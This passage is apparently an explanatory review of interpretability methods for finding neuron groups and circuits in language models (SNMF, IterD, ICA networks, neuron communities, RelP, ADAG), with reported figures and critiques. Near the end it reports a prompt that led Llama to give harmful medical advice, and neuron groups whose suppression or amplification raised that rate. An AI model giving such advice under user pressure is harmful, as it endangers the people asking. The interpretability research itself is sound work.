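Unlike an SAE trained on the same activations, SNMF has no encoder to compute its features on new tokens. It gives coefficients only for the tokens in A, so new text requires solving for the coefficients again or using a substitute. As a substitute, Shafran and colleagues use the cosine similarity between a group's weights and a token's activations.

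### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues ran SNMF on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with k set to 100, 200, 300 and 400. They built a very small data set by taking 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and having GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each.

Their detection test starts with a description of a group, which GPT-4o-mini writes from the inputs that activate it most. The same model then writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers take the highest similarity between the group and any token, average these values over the five sentences, and compute

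S = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A score of zero means the group responds equally to both kinds. More than 75% of the SNMF groups scored above zero across layers and models. In Llama, the average with k = 100 was 2.99 in the first layer, fell to 0.81 in layer 12, rose to 2.35 in layer 18 and dropped to 0.48 in the last layer. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer scores high because little information from other tokens has reached it yet. A larger k usually raised the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them, perhaps because the extra groups had no concepts left to capture.

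In the steering test, the researchers add a feature's direction while the model continues the words "I think that". They try seven strengths, each defined by how far it shifts the model's predictions. They test each strength with both signs because some features suppress a concept. Eight samples per setting give 112 continuations per feature. GPT-4o-mini rates each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the feature's best setting. The ratings seem reliable enough, since they had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human judgments on 50 examples.

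SNMF groups in Llama averaged 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last. These scores are low for a scale that ends at 2, especially since each feature was judged at its best setting. SNMF still scored higher than SAEs at every layer tested in both Llama and Gemma, and it often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised baseline that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. Shafran and colleagues think the baseline does less well because the sentences about the concept also contain unrelated concepts, which end up in the average.

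Groups that kept only 1% of the weights had a higher average steering score than groups that kept 5% or 10% at all five layers tested in Llama, although the differences are small compared with the spread between features. No setting was best for detection at every layer.

The comparison with SAEs is less convincing than the scores suggest, because neither kind of SAE baseline isolates the effect of the method. The first kind consists of public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama. These SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs instead of neuron activations, have thousands of features, and were trained on far more text. Shafran and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen features from them. Those features could reflect anything the SAE learned from general text, whereas the SNMF groups come from 200 sentences written to exemplify 20 concepts that already had clear descriptions.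 On detection, the SNMF groups scored about as well as these SAEs or better.

The second baseline does match SNMF in size and data, since these SAEs have 100 features and were trained on activations from the same 200 sentences. SNMF clearly beat them on detection. However, SAEs normally need enormous amounts of data, and these were trained with 500 passes over the same sentences. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and chose among 2,520 checkpoints, but report that training was unstable and that features tended to be either active too often or dead. The experiment is good evidence that SNMF works better when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about how the methods would compare with millions of tokens and thousands of features. The largest k in these benchmarks was 400.

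### What the groups share

Because groups can overlap, SNMF can show how a model reuses neurons for related concepts. Shafran and colleagues studied this by factoring Z itself. They started with 400 groups, factored those into 200, then 100, then 50, and finally adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the overall reconstruction error. On sentences about units of time in GPT-2 Small, groups for individual days merged into groups for the weekend or the middle of the week, and these merged into a group for days of the week.

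This is the reverse of feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several features of a larger one. Some merging is inevitable when 50 groups have to cover what 400 did before, so the overlap in neurons is stronger evidence. The groups for the seven days shared many neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen groups, and Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the weekdays.

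Shafran and colleagues then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's score for each day's name:

| Neurons amplified | Effect on the matching day | Effect on the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 | (all days match) |
| Exclusive to Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.2 to −3.3 |
| Exclusive to Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Exclusive to Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |

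The shared neurons promote days in general, while the exclusive neurons select a particular day, mostly by suppressing the other days. However, Thursday's neurons also slightly promote Wednesday, and Saturday's promote Sunday.

A broader test on 873 generated sentences checked whether a merged group promotes the same words as the groups beneath it. In Llama, 46% of the words the smaller groups promoted most were also among the merged group's top 50, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Some of this overlap is built in because the factorization writes each smaller group as a combination of merged groups, so they share neurons. The comparison with unrelated groups doesn't control for this. The weekday experiment is more informative because it separates the shared neurons from the exclusive ones.

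Researchers can also use a list of neurons to identify which weights to change. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses SNMF to remove a concept from a model. It factors each layer's activations separately, picks out the groups specific to the concept and erases them by editing the MLP's weight matrices. It also changes the model's token embeddings.

### A few broad modules across every layer

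SNMF treats each layer separately, so a group of neurons that work together across several layers appears in pieces, if at all. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides all of a model's MLP neurons into between 5 and 20 modules. It divides the input texts at the same time, so each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. The framework is called ULCMOD, and it uses an algorithm called IterD (iterative decoupling).

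The starting point is a table with one row per neuron and one column per text. Each entry A(u, s) is the average size of neuron u's activation over the tokens of text s, adjusted so that neurons with generally large activations don't dominate. IterD tries to maximise

L = density × balance

Density is the average of A(u, s) over all pairs in which the neuron and the text belong to the same module. Balance is the harmonic mean of the module sizes:

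balance = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ| × |Sₖ|))

where K is the number of modules, and |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. Density alone would favour one huge module and several tiny, very active ones. Suppose there are 200 neurons, 200 texts and two modules. An even split gives a balance of 10,000. If one module takes 190 neurons and 190 texts and the other gets ten of each, the balance drops to about 199, so the tiny module would need an extraordinary density to pay for itself.

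IterD begins with an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest L, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module. This finds a good division but doesn't guarantee the best one. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module, which Yu and colleagues describe as a simplification that captures only a neuron's primary function.

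They applied IterD to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The texts came in equal numbers from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 texts to find the modules and kept 1,400 for testing. For the test, they represented each text by its average activation in every module, a list of only K numbers, and trained a simple classifier to predict the category. These are the results for the 7B model with logistic regression, where the comparison is always with whichever of five standard clustering methods did best:

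| Modules | L, IterD (millions) | L, best other | Accuracy, IterD | Accuracy, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

IterD's large lead on L is weak evidence, because IterD is the only method in the table designed to maximise L. The classification results are stronger evidence, because none of the methods uses the category labels to form the modules. IterD's lead there is much smaller, amounting to 28 of the 1,400 test texts with ten modules. But it holds for all three models, all four values of K and both types of classifier that Yu and colleagues tried, so it probably isn't luck.

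Even so, the classifier shows only that module activity carries information about a text's topic. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the model loses the corresponding ability when a module is switched off. A module labelled "Algorithmic Programming" might contain many neurons that are active on code but contribute little to writing it.

The modules look sensible. In the 3B model, the programming module found with K = 10 splits at K = 20 into more specialised ones, including one for code analysis and debugging. The neurons in a module for short, direct queries are concentrated in the first layers, while those for algorithmic programming peak around layer 23. But the labels are very broad, because such a small set of modules cannot include one for something as specific as Tuesday. Qwen2.5 7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so with K = 10 an average module contains about 53,000.

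### Functional networks

Neuroscientists commonly use independent component analysis (ICA) to find brain regions that work together. ICA treats the recorded signals as mixtures of hidden sources and looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treating each recorded unit like a point in a brain scan and each token like a moment in time. Each source has a weight on every unit, and the units with its largest weights form what they call a functional network.

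However, their "neurons" are coordinates of the MLP output, not the hidden neurons that SNMF and IterD group. The experiments use GPT-2's 9,216 output coordinates (768 in each of 12 layers), whereas its MLPs have 36,864 hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues compared output coordinates with hidden neurons and found that the results can be very different, so these networks have only a weak link to hidden neurons.

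Masking the networks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues masked ten networks in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify news articles, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 55.6%, although the ten together made up less than 2% of the coordinates. Masking a random 15% of the coordinates lowered it only to 84.9%. Most of the effect came from a few networks. Masking a single network of 36 coordinates lowered accuracy to 57.5%, but six of the ten networks each lowered it by less than 2.5 percentage points when masked alone.

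In Qwen2.5 3B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 84% to zero. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. That looks like general damage to text generation and doesn't show that any network has a particular function. ICA may pick out the few coordinates with extreme values that transformers tend to depend on, and a random 15% would include only a few of those. Masking an equally small number of the largest coordinates would have been a better control.

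Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the coordinates that belong to at least one network. With 256 components, this left 1,281 of GPT-2's 9,216 coordinates, and the model classified news with 86.0% accuracy, almost as high as before. With ten components, it left only 86 coordinates, and accuracy dropped to 68.5%.

The same networks recur much less reliably in larger models. The researchers derived ten template networks from a pool of texts, then ran ICA separately on other texts and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled a template. Across four data sets, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5 3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3 6B. They suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses such networks to check whether one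 model derives from another. For example, the best-matching pair of networks in Llama 2 7B and its chat version had an average activity correlation of 0.95. The networks in *FNF* consist of coordinates of each layer's final output, which is one step further from the neurons.

### Small groups chosen by their effects

All the methods so far group units by their activity. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead group neurons by their influence on the model's predictions. On each of 10 million prompts, they estimate how much every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affects the most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. For each prompt, they keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They link two neurons if both are kept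 on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm then divides the resulting graph into tightly connected communities.

A community counts as an explanation of part of a prediction only if it passes three tests on new prompts. First, removing the community must substantially change the model's prediction. Second, the prediction must stay almost the same when the community is kept and the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed, except for a few that matter on a large share of all prompts and are always kept. Third, removing the community along with the neurons removed in the second test must change the prediction. Otherwise, the layers don't matter for that prompt and the second test is too easy to pass.

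One community of six neurons in six different layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On prompts that end in "an", removing these six changed the predictions drastically (median KL divergence 4.99). Keeping only the six and four of the always-included neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The six are largely interchangeable. In a smaller sample, removing any one of them made almost no difference, though removing several did. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, depends heavily on a single neuron.

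The method found thousands of communities, many with fewer than ten neurons. At least one community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Many communities relate to common phrases such as "each other" or suppress a particular word. Of the communities that a language model classified, only 3.7% involve retrieval or computation. Shilov and colleagues note that the remaining prompts may depend on many neurons at once, or that the method may have missed the relevant groups. For instance, the method analyzes only the last token of each prompt, so it cannot connect a neuron that processes a number with one that adds it up later.

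In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, communities made by shuffling neurons within each layer still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities. Nearly a third of the coverage might therefore come from having the right layers and generally influential neurons. Choosing the top neurons by activation, without gradients, gave about 2.7% coverage, no better than shuffling. This doesn't test SNMF or IterD directly, because both build their groups differently, but it is a good reason to distrust groups based on activity alone until someone has intervened on them. Shafran and colleagues did this for SNMF, but nobody has done it for the IterD modules.

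The groups also differ enormously in grain:

| Method | Units | Layers | Number of groups | Typical size | Can a unit belong to several? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | Neurons | One | 100–400 | About 143 in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
| Neuron communities | Neurons | 30 | Thousands | At most 128, often under 10 | Only at different settings of the algorithm |
| IterD | Neurons | All | 5–20 | About 26,500–106,000 in Qwen2.5 7B | No |
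| ICA networks | MLP output coordinates | All | 10–512 | 15–72 in GPT-2, with ten networks | Yes |

SNMF's overlapping groups are suited to studying how one layer combines neurons into a specific concept. An IterD module is more like a map of which parts of the model are most active on code or translation. The communities are small enough to study neuron by neuron and can span layers, but they leave about nine in ten prompts unexplained.

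### Grouping SAE features instead

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to learned features in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They start with the residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope, which have 16,384 features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. On a single prompt, they link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens have a correlation above 0.9. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and each connected set that remains becomes a component.

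Prompts about the capital of China gave one component for China and another for capitals. When Deng and colleagues switched off the China component and amplified one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Across ten countries, swapping the country this way worked in 96% of cases. Swapping the type of fact, such as capital for currency, worked in 93%, and swapping both at once in 90%. When the swaps used only the most influential feature for each concept, the success rates were 83%, 83% and 75%. Components may have done better partly because they change more of the model's activity than one feature does.

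The method was much less successful on verb tasks, such as giving a synonym or a past tense. Swapping the verb worked in 48% of cases, and swapping the task in 23%. Deng and colleagues also chose by hand which components represent each concept, with different rules for different tasks, so only the first stage is fully automatic. Their groups span layers without new training, but they can be no more closely tied to neurons than the SAE features they contain. When transcoders replaced SAEs in a trial on the translation task, steering succeeded in about 27% of cases.

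## Can single neurons serve as features without training?

Single neurons can serve as features without training because they already exist in the model. Researchers have to construct neuron groups before studying them. A single-neuron feature is itself a neuron, so its link to neurons is complete by definition. Single neurons are also available at every stage of the model's training, whereas using dictionaries to follow a model through training takes extra computation. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so using neurons as features leaves no reconstruction error.

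These advantages don't all hold at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the exact sum for one layer has 9,216 terms per token, far too many to read. Dropping most of them to shorten the list brings back the error. The case for neurons depends on whether people can understand individual neurons, and on whether a small number of them can explain something the model does. Each question is the focus of a recent study.

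### The MLP as a key-value memory

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) builds on Geva and co-authors' view of the MLP (or feed-forward layer) as a memory. Each neuron's input weights act as a key, and its output direction is the value stored under that key. The better the incoming vector matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream.

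In a transcoder's terms, the keys are the encoder, the values are the decoder and the neurons' activations are the features. Ye and colleagues could therefore run neurons through SAEBench, the test suite that Karvonen and colleagues built for SAEs. They tried three variants:

- The plain variant uses all the activations as they are.
- The top-k variant keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values on each token, with k = 10 in the main experiments, and sets the rest to zero.
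- The normalized variant rescales every output direction to length 1 and multiplies the activation by the original length. A neuron with activation 1 and an output direction of length 5 contributes more than one with activation 2 and length 1, but only the rescaled activations (5 and 2) show this.

Normalization made almost no difference. The implementation in the paper's appendix rescales after the top-k selection, so normalization cannot change which neurons are selected. This would explain why the top-k variant accounts for exactly the same share of variance with and without it.

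The study covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Transcoders were available only for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. As a baseline, Ye and colleagues also tested neurons in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing. These are the scores for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing (higher is better) | Absorption (lower is better) | Automated interpretability (higher is better) |
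|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.699 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.782 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.790 |
| All neurons | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.710 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.160 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.772 |
| Neurons of a random model | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.679 |

The ten strongest neurons explain very little variance, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because the SAE and the transcoder have around 100 and 90 features active per token, respectively.

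### What a random model reveals about probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment. It compares each unit's average activation on texts with and without the concept and selects the one, two or five units with the largest differences. It then trains a simple classifier on those units and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

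Neurons score almost as well as the SAE and the transcoder on this test, but so does an untrained model with random weights. Ye and colleagues suggest that probes on the untrained model pick up unintended signals in the data. Random weights still produce different activations for different words, so a classifier can succeed by detecting words that are common in one class of texts.

It therefore makes more sense to measure gains from 0.798 than from zero. The SAE then gains 0.048, the transcoder 0.056 and the neurons 0.029, so the neurons look considerably worse than they do on raw scores. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the SAE gains 0.042 over the random model and the neurons 0.039. Scores also vary so much between data sets that two standard errors come to about 0.15 or more for each of the three methods on Gemma. That is several times the differences between the methods,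 so the test can't rank them.

The ten strongest neurons score even lower than the random model. The random model keeps all its activations, while the top-k variant discards nearly all of its own before probing, so the lower score doesn't mean that training made the neurons less informative.

A unit can score high on a probing task without standing for the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with eight transcoders on 113 probing tasks, and the neurons matched or beat the transcoder on every model. The transcoders did better mainly on two-word phrases, so the researchers built a larger test with 1,500 such phrases. The neurons still averaged 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. The neurons' figure was higher,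 at 20.1%, in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs and has far more neurons in total.

### Absorption

SAEs are prone to absorption, a fault that neurons seem to avoid. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalises active features. The SAE can therefore add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active feature instead of two. Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

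As an example of absorption, Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that is active on 95% of tokens that start with S but fails to activate on an arbitrary 5%. Anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of those tokens. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers who want more features, with fewer active at once, therefore risk making absorption worse.

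The SAEBench version of the test uses the first letters of words. A supervised probe finds the direction p that represents a given letter, and the test then measures how much each feature contributes along p. If aᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ its direction, the score is

absorption = Σ_other aᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (Σ_other aᵢ(dᵢ · p) + Σ_main aᵢ(dᵢ · p))

where the main features are the ones that best detect the letter and the others are those that make up for their failures. If the main features contribute 3 and the others 1, the score is 0.25.

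Neurons score 0.000 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.025 for the transcoder and 0.087 for the SAE. This makes sense because ordinary training doesn't penalize the number of active neurons. But the random model, which has learned nothing about letters, also scores low, at 0.007. A low score shows that neurons don't have this particular fault, but it is little evidence of how well they represent the concept.

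### Are neurons as easy to understand?

SAEs did slightly but consistently better than neurons on automated interpretability. Ye and colleagues closed most of the gap by keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token, which raised the neurons' score from 0.710 to 0.772. Weak activations seem to be the reason neurons are hard to describe, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test also suggests this.

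The SAEs' largest lead was on spurious correlation removal. This test takes a classifier that predicts people's professions but has learned to rely on gender, switches off the 20 units most closely linked to gender, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE recovered 17%, compared with 4% for the neurons. Because a concept can survive in any units that remain, a low score suggests that gender is spread over more than 20 neurons. Ye and colleagues found the results highly unstable and advise caution, with scores ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units were removed.

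They put more trust in RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. On Gemma 2 2B, the edits changed the intended fact in only 0.2% of cases for the SAE, 1.0% for the transcoder and 1.2% for the neurons. All the methods left the other facts unchanged at least 94% of the time, but an edit that does nothing would also leave them unchanged, so these results mostly show that all the methods failed.

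One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from the same layer, without knowing which method they came from, by reading the ten texts that activated each most strongly. A unit counted as superficial if it responded to something like a particular word, and as conceptual if it responded to a broader idea, such as a topic:

| | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
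| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most interpretable features, but most of its lead came from superficial ones. The differences in conceptual features are too small to be meaningful with one judge and 50 units per method. Well over half of the SAE units and of the neurons made no sense to the judge. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only a limited advantage over neurons. That is fair on these tests, but the advantage is limited partly because several of the tests can barely distinguish a trained model from a random one.

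### How to score a circuit

Even understandable neurons are of little use for explaining a behaviour that involves tens of thousands of them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) concluded that circuits made of neurons have to be much larger than circuits made of SAE features. They studied subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. They paired each sentence with a counterfactual that changes only whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The athletes that the managers like".

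Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over the data set, then measure m again. Two scores describe the result:

faithfulness = (m(only C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all except C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

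where m(nothing) is the preference with every unit replaced by its average. Suppose that m is 5 in the full model and 1 with nothing left. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If removing the circuit lowers m to 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness.

Neither score is enough by itself. If a model had two copies of a mechanism, each able to do the job alone, one copy would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. But removing that copy would leave the other working, so its completeness would also be 1, the worst result.

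Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing a few features eliminated the behaviour, but doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds. The comparison somewhat favoured the feature circuits, because they could include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as units, which contain whatever the SAEs missed. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

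### Integrated gradients

Finding a circuit requires estimating how much each unit matters. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one unit's activation with its value on the counterfactual sentence and reruns the model. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons at every token position, so patching each one separately would take far too long.

A gradient can quickly approximate the effect for all units at once. If v is a unit's activation on the original sentence and v′ is its activation on the counterfactual, the estimate is (v − v′) times the gradient of m with respect to v. This can fail for large changes because the gradient only describes how m responds to small changes in v. Suppose m = min(v, 1), with v = 3 and v′ = 0. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at v = 3 is zero because m is already at its maximum, so the estimate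 is zero.

Integrated gradients average the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

score(v) = (v − v′) × (1/n) Σᵢ ∂m/∂v, measured at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′)

where i runs from 1 to n. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 after that. The average is ⅓, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. With n = 10 the measurements are at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0. Three of the ten gradients are 1, so the score is 0.9. Extra steps reduce this error but also take extra backward passes.

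### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The idea is to run the model normally, then compute gradients as if its nonlinear parts were linear. Each of these parts multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. RelP holds this multiplier, or divisor, at the value it had on the sentence in question:

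| Operation | What it does | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divides a vector by its typical size before a layer reads it | The divisor |
| SiLU, the φ in Llama's gated neurons | Turns x into x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | Adds up information from several positions, each with its own weight | The weights |

The one remaining nonlinearity is the multiplication in a gated neuron, where both factors depend on the MLP's input. If the factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Without this half rule, scores would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

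The final score has the same form as before:

score(v) = (v − v′) × gradient of m through the linearised model

In the earlier example, the same trick treats min(v, 1) as v times a frozen factor of ⅓. The gradient is then ⅓ and the score is 1, which is correct. But if v′ were 1 instead of 0, the true effect would be zero. Integrated gradients would give zero, whereas the frozen factor would give ⅔. Freezing is therefore not more accurate in principle, and experiments have to justify its use.

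Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for the plain gradient method and 0.956 for RelP. These tests scored whole MLP outputs, so they don't show how well RelP works on single neurons.

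### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested this by repeating the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the units that scored highest on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence structures, then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They used the linearised model only to choose the units and took the measurements on the original model.

They changed two things from the experiment of Marks and colleagues. First, they used MLP activations, the values immediately after the MLP's nonlinearity. The earlier study had instead taken its "neurons" from the coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. With integrated gradients, this change gave the hundredfold reduction in circuit size relative to MLP output coordinates, though the circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

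Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. RelP also slightly improved results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream.

The distribution of scores helps explain why MLP activations do so well. A few neurons have very large scores, so a small circuit captures most of the total effect. The important neurons are also spread across the model's layers, while the important MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two.

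These results overturn the general conclusion that neuron circuits must be large, but they don't show what would happen in Pythia-70M. The figures of 1,500 and 200 come from different models, and Llama, unlike Pythia, has gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model hold more features without making its activations less sparse. The hundredfold difference is more reliable because it comes from comparisons within one model, and Arora and colleagues found it again in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, SAEs with four times as many features barely changed the size of the SAE circuits.

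"Nearly perfect" also refers only to how well the 200 neurons account for the MLPs' contribution to the choice of verb. The experiment replaces only the type of unit under test, so attention keeps running when most of the neurons are fixed at their averages. The 200 neurons therefore don't account for how information about the subject reaches the verb's position. They also don't form a simple diagram. When the researchers selected connections between neurons as well, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

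### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with one obvious variable, whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues also used a task closer to reasoning, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this behaviour in a Claude model with cross-layer transcoders.

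Using RelP on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, after excluding 12 neurons that seem to be active on everything. With the help of automatic descriptions, they then picked 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories from the Claude study, although the model and the units differ.

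To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activation of every neuron in a group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The hand-picking and the choice of a separate multiplier for each group weaken this evidence, since both could have let the researchers find what they expected.

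A more systematic test scaled the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in the data set. For a majority of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Finding this neuron required no dictionary, and its role is consistent across questions that name different cities.

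However, the labels don't describe everything the neurons do. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". These neurons have a clear role in this prompt but may well do something different in others.

Automatic descriptions can also miss a neuron's role entirely. Arora and colleagues found neurons that distinguish the sums in addition problems by their last digit. One of them contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its description mentions the format of years in texts about American presidents. To check the last-digit finding, they also looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3 or 7, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none that did much better than chance.

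### Making neuron circuits readable

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to cluster the neurons and for better automatic descriptions. They also note that their code computes many gradients one after another and uses hardware inefficiently.

A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates most of this work. For each neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write and score a description of each group.

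The first calculation matters because many neurons respond to information from much earlier in the text. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A description based on the words around a neuron's strongest activation can therefore miss the cause of that activation.

On the capitals questions, ADAG produced 64 groups, a number the researchers chose by hand. Switching off the one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own. The groups are also not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1.

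The researchers also compared a language model's descriptions of eight groups that people had assembled earlier with a human expert's. Both sets of descriptions predicted which words activate a group about equally well (0.77 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and the language model's were better at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). But the language model's scores are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen with the same scoring system, so its lead may be partly due to that selection.

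Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of 50 responses. In the prompt, a user in a hurry complains about earlier "ridiculous" answers and asks which of five leftover pills to take. One group of 13 neurons responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards safe answers. Switching this group off raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Another group, of 23 neurons, responds to "ridiculous". Doubling its activations raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%, and switching the group off lowered the rate to 12%.

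## Do the features of trained dictionaries correspond to neurons?

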